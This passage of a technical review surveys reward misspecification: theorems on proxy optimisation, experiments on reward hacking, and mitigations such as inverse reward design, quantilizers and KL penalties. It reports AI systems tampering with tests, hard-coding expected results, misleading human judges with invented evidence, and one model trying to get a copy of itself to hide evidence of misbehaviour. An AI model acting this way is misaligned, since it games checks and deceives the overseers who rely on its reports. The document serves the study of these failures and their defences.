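The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Suppose P can carry at most K bits of information about V, where K can be arbitrarily small. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and moves towards those with a high P, subject to a penalty for KL divergence from its starting point. The optimisation pressure λ sets how far it moves. If some of those starting policies are in fact better than others, then some P within the K-bit limit and some λ above zero give an expected V higher than C.

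To prove this, Marklund and colleagues choose P to be a scaled-down copy of V plus independent Gaussian noise. At a pressure of zero, expected V equals C. They then calculate how fast it changes as the pressure starts to rise:

$$\text{initial rate of gain} = \eta \times \text{average variance of } V \text{ among the starting policies},$$

where η is the scale of the copy. The rate is positive, so a slight pressure has to help.

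The theorem proves that some helpful P and some helpful level of pressure exist. A designer who already has a P can't use the theorem to tell whether that P helps or how much pressure to apply. If the errors in P are largest where V is lowest, even slight pressure may do harm.

The gain may also be very small. Suppose one policy is worth 0.4 and another 0.6, and the designer can't tell which is which, so C is 0.5. If η is 0.01 and the noise on each policy's score has a standard deviation of 1, the better policy has the higher P about 50.06% of the time. Always choosing the policy with the higher P then raises expected V from 0.5 to 0.5001, which satisfies the theorem. The proof guarantees only an improvement of unknown size over C, which is weaker than the "valuable outcomes" described in the paper's summary.

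Karwowski and colleagues offer more practical guidance because their rule specifies when to stop for any given P, but the designer has to know θ to use it.

### Safe, lagging and harmful limits

As an agent pushes the proxy P towards its maximum, the intended value V may reach its own maximum, rise by less than P, or fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi define similar categories but apply them only to random errors.

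| How P differs from V | V as the agent nears the highest P | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the same best policy | reaches its maximum, perhaps after a dip | safe |
| P omits attributes that the agent leaves unchanged | rises with P | safe |
| Independent error, lighter tail than V | keeps rising | safe |
| Independent Gaussian error | rises by a fixed share of the gain in P | lags |
| Independent error, heavier tail than V | returns to the average | lags |
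| P has a different best policy | often rises, then may fall | may be harmful |
| P omits attributes that compete for resources | falls, without limit if the floor is low enough | harmful |
| Large errors fall mostly on bad policies | falls | harmful |
| P is fixed and carries too few bits about V | drops below the threshold for catastrophe | harmful, if outcomes are as assumed |

The same P can move from one row to another as the agent improves. Its errors may be nearly independent of V until the agent can reach exploits, after which the largest errors fall on the policies with the lowest V. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in reward models do not rule this out, because a light-tailed error can still be largest where V is lowest.

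## Experiments on proxy optimisation as agents grow stronger

The theorems describe when V can fall as an agent optimises P harder, but we need experiments to find out how often it does. These experiments have to measure V, which designers normally cannot do, so researchers choose tasks with a measurable stand-in for V, such as an answer key, a hidden set of tests or a second reward function. They keep the stand-in out of training and train an agent on P. They then make the agent more capable or optimise P for longer, and track both P and the stand-in.

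### Larger networks in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early study of this kind, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They simulated road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation they chose a true reward to serve as V. They then wrote nine faulty versions in total, across the four simulations, to serve as P.

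In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to merge onto a highway from a ramp. V rewards short commutes, while P rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks parked the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway didn't have to make room for it, so the average speed rose. But the people in the parked car were stuck, so the average commute became longer.

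| Simulation | Fault in P | Does V fall as the network grows? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | gives health too little weight | no | no |
| COVID-19 | ignores political cost | yes | yes |
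| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | uses health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt drops phase transitions. At a certain network size, the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour, and this switch is hard to predict from the scores of smaller agents. They also tested three automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector did at most slightly better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

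Pan and colleagues mainly measured capability by network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried finer control, better information and longer training. Finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered V while P stayed about the same, so a designer who watched only P would have missed the drop. More COVID-19 testing, which tells the agent more about how many people are infected, had a similar but smaller effect.

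In Riverraid, when P gave too little weight to smooth movement, V rose with P early in training but fell as training continued. This kind of fault in P did no harm when the network grew. A proxy can therefore be safe with some ways of strengthening an agent but not with others.

Most of the proxies would have passed a simple check for agreement with V. Pan and colleagues report the correlation between P and V for four tasks, and it was negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with speed. In the other three tasks, training on P weakened the correlation but left it high.

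Whether a drop in V is harmful depends on how the researchers defined V. In the insulin task, agents with larger networks did more to protect the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. V includes only money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so preventing one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 extra units. Many doctors would probably prefer the policy that scores worse on V. The car that never leaves the ramp is a clearer failure, since nobody would want that policy. The researchers also built the proxies to be faulty, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real designers' proxies fail.

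### A gold model in place of people

Measuring people's preferences repeatedly is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It scored pairs of answers, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as P, then optimised a language model against each one. The gold model served as V and had no influence on this optimisation.

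The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest P, without changing the language model. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the language model a little at each step.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure V from its starting average. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold scores:

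$$V_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad V_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own α and β. Roughly, α sets how fast V rises at first, and β sets how soon the errors in P make it fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where V is α²/4β, and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. V peaks at 1 with about 148 answers, falls to 0.75 at about 22,000 and would return to 0 at about 24 million. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the d at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

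V rose and fell over a much larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal values of P, though V peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models made P safer to optimise, because β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

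The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher V than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between P and V. Gao and colleagues had thought the larger model might overoptimise sooner.

This seems to conflict with the traffic results, but Gao and colleagues compared language models that had moved equally far from their starting points, whereas Pan and colleagues let each network find whatever behaviour earned the most P. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

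The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. If it overrates confident answers and the small models learn the same error from its labels, P and V will rise together and the result will look like a success. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out this source of overoptimisation, so their curves may understate the real problem. They also thought their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

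### What later gold-model experiments changed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the main pattern with openly available models and a different gold model. For best-of-n, however, the researchers had to corrupt 25% of the preference labels to make the decline easy to see. With clean labels and a modest number of answers, V may never start to fall.

The decline also occurs with direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference comparisons without first building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of V and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

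Extreme overoptimisation can be easy to spot. In an example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), a model was asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community. Its answer names no company and repeats phrases about compliance, integrity and trust until it runs out of space. The answer scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model.

Developers can also collect fresh preferences and train a new reward model after each round of optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this procedure with reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the larger ones consistently led to higher gold scores.

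Progress from collecting more preference data is slower. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest V. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

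On that curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to about 1.2 billion would raise the peak by as much as going from 600 to 300,000. On a curve based on log M, which fitted the smallest proxies almost as well, the same gain would take 150 million comparisons. Both figures extend the curves far beyond the data, but both imply that the returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find the best number of answers. A designer without a gold model could easily stop too early or too late.

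### Approval from human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the problem extends to real people. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Correctness served as V. Readers without a time limit determined the correct answers about the passages, and a full set of tests determined whether the programs were correct.

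For the reading task, P was a reward model. One version was trained on human judgments of similar answers and another on general human preferences about chatbot responses. For programming, P was whether the program passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests of their own.

The researchers then paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after training, with bonuses for accuracy. They had three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program. Correctness barely improved, but people approved more answers, including more of the wrong ones:

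| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The judges had not become careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

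After training, the models were better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote, although the models had never seen those tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the faulty reward caused the problem, since the training method was the same.

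The study varied how much the models had optimised P, not how capable they were. Both had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The judges also worked under time limits, so the error rates may not apply to experts who can check an answer without one.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, especially where no automatic check exists. This lets researchers separately vary the size of the judge and the size of the model being trained.

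Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was based on its confidence that the solution was right. V was the share of 200 unseen problems that the model solved. The smaller model had these results after 150 training steps with judges from the Qwen2.5 family:

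| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A larger judge from the same family did less damage, but even the largest produced no lasting gain. The largest judge also accepted some plain mistakes, including a solution in which the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

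Training on the correct answers shows how much of this was due to the judges. With that reward, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, a gain that no judge reliably produced. The smaller model had no clear gain even with the correct answers, so something other than the judges may have kept it from improving. But its accuracy in that run ended close to where it started, so the judge probably caused the fall to 9%.

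Wang also examined whether a model fools a judge sooner when the two are closer in ability. In one planned comparison, the 0.5-billion-parameter model exploited a 3-billion judge sooner than the 1.5-billion model exploited a 7-billion judge, even though the first pair was further apart. How deeply a model fooled its judge depended more on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start than on the gap in ability. However, twelve pairings of model and judge were too few to rule out an effect of that gap.

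*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers larger models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models answered medical questions, and a weak judge, serving as P, checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger language models served as V. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel. The panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge began to credit during training, and this share grew at a similar rate for every model size. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger models did better on V but were no less prone to exploit P.

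A judge that does well on a fixed test may still be a poor source of rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using rewards from judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories written by people. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak V.

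V was an Elo rating, computed from head-to-head comparisons in which the gold model picked the winners. When judge and writer both had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The writer trained by a non-reasoning judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the worse result.

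When judges answered immediately, making them larger improved the writing, even if they were already larger than the writer. Making reasoning judges larger helped less consistently.

The gold model is a particular weakness here because quality in fiction is hard to define. Raychev and colleagues trained it on votes for stories on Reddit, and its judgements matched those votes 79% of the time on stories outside its training data. Nobody knows how well its judgements match those of readers on stories written to score highly with a judge. A limited follow-up that used a different judge to represent V was inconclusive.

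### Automatic tests as rewards

Persuasion works less well on software tests than on a judge, but a program can pass the tests without doing its job. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained versions of its o3-mini model on programming tasks. With a weak grader that checked only whether the tests passed, the model learned to tamper with the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating approached 80%. With a stronger grader that penalised tampering, the model did not learn to cheat. Improving P prevented this exploit, but a grader can penalise only the exploits it detects.

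*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models on the same kind of automatic checks while tracking a true reward. Some models learned to exploit the checks and others did not. The models were also less likely to exploit the tests on a harder set of programming problems. The paper attributes this to exploits being harder to carry out there, so a low rate of exploitation may reflect a lack of ability.

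*SpecBench* (2026) provides evidence that greater capability can narrow the gap between performance on a proxy and performance on the real goal. Coding agents built software from a written specification and could see one set of tests, while a hidden set checked whether the software worked in realistic use. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, because they were better at inferring the specification's purpose, but even the strongest models had some gap.

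This seems to be the opposite of the traffic result, in which larger networks did worse on V. Greater capability makes an agent better at finding exploits, but it also makes honest work easier. If the agent can already earn close to the maximum P honestly, an exploit adds little. In the traffic task, letting the car merge could not raise average speed as much as stopping it on the ramp, so a stronger agent had a reason to stop it.

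### Frontier models and their scorers

The most advanced models, often called frontier models, usually differ from their predecessors in data, training tasks and developers' efforts to prevent cheating, as well as in capability. A trend across generations therefore cannot isolate the effect of capability.

Encouragingly, Anthropic's newer and more capable reasoning models exploited programming tests less often in *EvilGenie* (2025). Three commercial coding agents also did so much more often when the problem was ambiguous. They wrote the expected test results into their programs on one, three and none of the 145 clearly stated problems, and on four, three and two of the nine ambiguous ones, though nine is a very small sample.

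*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) shows that a highly capable model can have a low exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of zero and completed more than 86% of the tasks, while the older GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9% and completed 79.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%.

A model that never exploits loopholes on one benchmark may still do so on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with deliberately planted loopholes. Exploitation rates varied widely between models and between loopholes, even loopholes of the same type, and a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

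*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found worse results on very hard software problems. Nearly every frontier model tested tried to obtain an existing answer instead of working one out, even though the researchers had closed the obvious leaks. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, where honest work was least likely to succeed. The researchers suspect the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. They did not test OpenAI's GPT models, for technical reasons.

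METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem with one of those models in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

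| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluation itself may account for part of the cheating rate.

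The evaluation was not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR might worry more if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A fall in detected exploitation could therefore mean that models exploit scorers less or that they hide it better. According to METR, ruling out better hiding requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations do not provide.

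## What to give a strong agent when the objective is uncertain

A designer who cannot write down V usually has some idea of what it might be. Suppose the candidates are V₁, V₂ and so on, and the designer thinks Vᵢ is the intended objective with probability bᵢ. Nobody can score an agent by V itself, but the designer can score it by the intended value to expect from it, given those beliefs:

$$\bar V(\pi) = \sum_i b_i\, V_i(\pi).$$

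The optimal reward problem is then to choose the reward whose agent has the highest V̄. Sorg's proof works for any score, so an unbounded agent should have V̄ as its reward, and by the designer's beliefs no other reward can do better. This assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about V and that the designer is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1.

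### Averaging over the designer's beliefs

V̄ equals P if the designer expects P's errors to average to zero on every policy. This condition fails when exploits are possible, because a very high P on a strange policy gives the designer more reason to suspect that P is too high than too low.

In the software agent example, careful work is worth 0.8 for certain. P gives the exploit 1.0, and the designer thinks this is right with probability q, perhaps because the tests the agent rewrote really were faulty. Otherwise the exploit is worth nothing. Its average value is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so an agent rewarded with V̄ chooses it only if q exceeds 0.8. At q = 0.6, the designer thinks P is probably right about the exploit, but the agent should still do careful work.

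When q is below 0.8, a designer who compares rewards by V̄ will therefore accept a reward that gives nothing for the exploit, even though it lowers P.

The average makes sense only if the candidates share a scale. Multiplying every value in V₁ by 100 leaves V₁'s ranking of policies unchanged, but V₁ will then dominate the average. The designer has to decide separately how much of one candidate is worth a unit of another, because the probabilities don't determine this.

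### What questions and caution add

If the agent can ask the designer whether the exploit is acceptable, it takes the exploit when the exploit is worth 1 and otherwise does careful work, which is worth 0.8. The expected value is then q + 0.8(1 − q). At q = 0.5 this is 0.9, compared with 0.8 without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the value by less than 0.1.

An agent whose reward is the fixed average has no reason to ask, because the answer would not change its reward. To make use of answers, the reward has to average over beliefs that take the history h into account:

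$$\bar V(h) = \sum_i \Pr(V_i \mid h)\, V_i(h).$$

This is still a function from histories to numbers, so the convergence result still applies. The designer now has to give the agent both a list of candidates and an account of how its observations, including the designer's answers, are evidence about V.

A risk-averse designer would give up some expected value to avoid a bad outcome. One way to model this is diminishing marginal utility, where each extra unit of V matters less than the last. If the designer cares about the square root of V, careful work is worth √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and the exploit is still worth q, so the exploit is better only if q exceeds 0.89. Forethought, a research organisation that proposes building risk-averse AIs, points out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility. The agent still maximises an average, but it averages the utility of each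 Vᵢ instead of Vᵢ itself.

A stricter rule is to judge each policy by the candidate objective under which it scores lowest. The agent then does careful work at any q below 1, even if the designer is 99.9% sure that the exploit is fine.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent infer the designer's beliefs from the reward the designer wrote and the training environment the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in that environment that is good by the true objective.

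In their model, the value of a history is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w\* be the true weights and w̃ the weights the designer wrote. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment M̃, so that w\*·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. Then

$$\Pr(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\right).$$

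β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. When β is zero, the designer writes a reward at random, and as β grows, the designer becomes almost certain to write the best one.

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w:

$$\Pr(w^*=w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,\Pr(w), \qquad Z(w)=\int \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi')\,d\tilde w'.$$

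Pr(w) is the prior probability of w, before anyone has seen the written reward. The normaliser Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward w̃′ the designer could have written, where φ̃′ is the behaviour that w̃′ would have produced.

To see what the normaliser does, suppose Alice, the engineer with the robot, could have written only two rewards. Under one, which penalises grass, the robot takes a detour over dirt, and under the other, which ignores grass, it drives straight across. She wrote the one that penalises grass. The agent starts with two equally likely candidates for what she wants, and β is 1.

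| Candidate | Value of detour | Value of straight route | Chance that Alice penalises grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| She minds grass | 5 | 3 | e⁵/(e⁵ + e³) = 0.88 |
| She does not mind grass | 5 | 6 | e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁶) = 0.27 |

The probability that she minds grass rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77, and with β at 3 it would rise to 0.95. Both candidates assign the detour the same value, so the numerators are equal and all of the evidence comes from the denominators, which depend on what else she could have written.

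Each candidate can be split into two versions, one that penalizes lava and one that ignores it. The training environment has no lava, so Alice was equally likely to write what she wrote under either version. The agent therefore learns something about grass, but its beliefs about lava don't change, and it knows that it has learned nothing about lava.

The normaliser is a short sum when there are two possible rewards, but with continuous weights it is an integral over infinitely many rewards, and the agent would have to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour each one produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of rewards. The other replaces it with an integral over all possible histories, which amounts to inferring Alice's objective as if she had demonstrated the behaviour φ̃ herself β times.

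### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject having the agent use these probabilities to maximise the average reward, because that is equivalent to planning with the average weights. If lava is as likely to be good as bad under these probabilities, its average weight is zero, and the agent drives into it.

That outcome depends on the starting beliefs. If the designer thought unfamiliar terrain was usually worse than dirt and included that belief in Pr(w), the average reward would steer the robot around lava. Risk aversion partly makes up for starting beliefs that leave this out.

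The planner in their experiments samples sets of weights from the posterior and looks for the path that does best under the worst set in the sample. It can pick one worst case for the whole path or a new one at every step. Picking a new one at every step is more cautious, and it was much more robust in a preliminary comparison. The researchers' explanation is that the per-step version can avoid a bad type of terrain if just one sampled set of weights gives it a low reward, whereas the whole-path version needs a single set that gives all the bad types low rewards.

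Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every feature can change what a worst-case planner chooses, though it doesn't affect an agent that maximises the average. If the designer measures features relative to route 2, that route scores zero under every candidate reward, and the planner will take it unless route 1 is better under all of them. Measuring from the starting position tends to make an unsure robot stay put. Measuring from the average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

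### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a grid of grass, dirt, targets and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that inferred the objective and planned cautiously, and counted the runs in which each robot touched lava.

The robot could recognise each terrain directly in two conditions. In the first, the designer had simply forgotten about lava, and the inferring robots largely avoided it. In the second, one of the two sensors read lava as a target, and the inferring robots headed for targets on which both sensors agreed.

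In two harder conditions, the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each square and no lava detector. The written reward was meant to give 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers used 1,000 examples of these three terrains to fit a linear formula from the measurements to the reward. The inferring robots still avoided lava, because a formula that penalised lava would have fitted the training terrain as well as the one they received. In the other version, a classifier labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, and the reward used its labels. All of the robots did worse here. A classifier with no label for lava will mistake some of it for a target, and the robot then has to reason from labels that don't distinguish the two.

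The measure favours caution because it counts contact with lava but not arrival at the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planning method after trying several on the features from the first two conditions, which makes those results less surprising. They acknowledge that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as carefully as lava. If P was right about the new terrain, the robot would miss out on reward by being cautious. They expect the posterior to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions.

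### What the inference takes for granted

The robot needs to know which environment Alice had in mind. If it wrongly believes that she had considered lava, it will treat the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless, which is worse than being uncertain about it. The opposite mistake is less harmful. If she did consider lava and left out the penalty because the robot is fireproof, a robot that doesn't know this takes a needless detour. For a chatbot that millions of people will use, nobody could list the situations its developers had in mind.

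The set of candidates must also include something close to V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour. A weighted sum of these values probably can't express "avoid lava but not targets", so inference won't find that objective.

Inverse reward design also models the designer's errors as random, with serious errors being rare. Booth and colleagues' participants instead made a systematic error. Given the reward whose best policy is to drink forever, an agent using inverse reward design would conclude that the designer probably wanted endless drinking. A low β would weaken that conclusion, but it would also weaken correct ones.

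*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same caution to learned rewards. Before best-of-n picks an answer, the method subtracts a penalty from each answer's score, with larger penalties for more unusual answers. If the penalty is large enough on unusual answers and small on ordinary good ones, the adjusted score is never too high, and is only slightly too low for good answers. Those two conditions guarantee a small loss. The method doesn't need a theory of what the designer was thinking, but it needs a measure of unusualness that is high wherever the reward model is wrong.

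### Choosing from the top of an ordinary range

Another approach keeps P unchanged but limits how hard the agent optimises it. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks the actions by P and picks one at random from the top fraction f, weighting each action by its probability in the base distribution.

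No action can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's, and every action has a hidden cost that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\text{cost}(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a D(a)\,\text{cost}(a).$$

Picking from the top 10% of actions does at most ten times as much harm on average as picking from the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps harm within these limits.

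Suppose human programmers do careful work 20% of the time, do sloppy work 79.9% of the time and use the exploit 0.1% of the time. The top 10% by P consists of the exploit and about half of the careful work, so a quantilizer with f = 0.1 uses the exploit 1% of the time and does careful work otherwise. Its V is 0.79, compared with 0.32 for the programmers and 0 for an agent that maximises P. At f = 0.01 it uses the exploit 10% of the time and V falls to 0.72. At f = 0.001 it always uses the exploit and V falls to 0.

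Under this bound, the quantilizer can still cause up to 1/f times the expected harm of the base distribution. If the exploit did 1,000 units of damage instead of none, the programmers would cause one unit per job on average, and the quantilizer with f = 0.1, which was meant to improve on them, would cause ten.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilizing has the best guarantee. If P never underrates an action, and overrates actions by k on average in the base distribution, then

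$$V(Q) \;\ge\; P(Q) - \frac{k}{f}.$$

In the programming example, k is about 0.08, nearly all of it from sloppy work. At f = 0.1 the true value is 0.79, but the guarantee is slightly below zero because it has to allow for all of the error falling within the top tenth. If P can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either copying the base distribution or maximising P has a better guarantee than anything in between. If P can be wrong without limit in both directions, only copying has any guarantee.

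Carey also tested quantilizers on three games. Agents that maximised P exploited it in every game. In one, a hopping robot whose P was its forward lean fell over. The quantilizers, which learned to copy the demonstrations with the highest P, beat these agents in all three games. Compared with agents that copied every demonstration, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and in pinball. The guarantee applied only in pinball.

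Quantilizers have trouble with long tasks. An agent that quantilizes five decisions in a row with f = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of decisions 10⁵ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of base distribution. There is also no established way to train a quantilizer, which a reply on Forethought's newsletter describes as an open problem.

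Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that control robots from images and instructions. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores. With 75 candidates, the researchers also tried a softer rule that favours high scorers without always choosing the top one. They tested four degrees of softness on 60 cases, ten times each. No single degree was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations across every type of scoring error, and the researchers call the remedy modest.

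### Staying close to a trusted policy

The KL penalty on chatbots also limits optimisation. If π₀ is the starting policy and λ is the size of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{P(a)/\lambda}.$$

With the programmers as the starting policy, the agent uses the exploit on 3% of jobs at λ = 0.1, 21% at λ = 0.05 and 99% at λ = 0.02. A designer who can't measure V has no obvious way to tell which of these values is safe, and if P's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may fail at any value of λ.

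*Correlated Proxies* derives a different penalty by assuming that P is r-correlated with V, meaning that the two have a correlation of r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. A designer checks roughly this when testing a proxy on ordinary behaviour. The assumption doesn't limit how far P and V diverge elsewhere.

The programming example shows that the assumption rules out little. P and V have a correlation of 0.99 on the programmers' own mixture of work, because the exploit is too rare there to affect the correlation, but maximising P still destroys all of the value.

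The paper measures distance from the base policy by visit frequencies, which are visit counts scaled to add up to 1. Let μ(s, a) be how often the new policy takes action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) how often the base policy does. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}.$$

If the new policy goes only where the base policy sometimes goes, then

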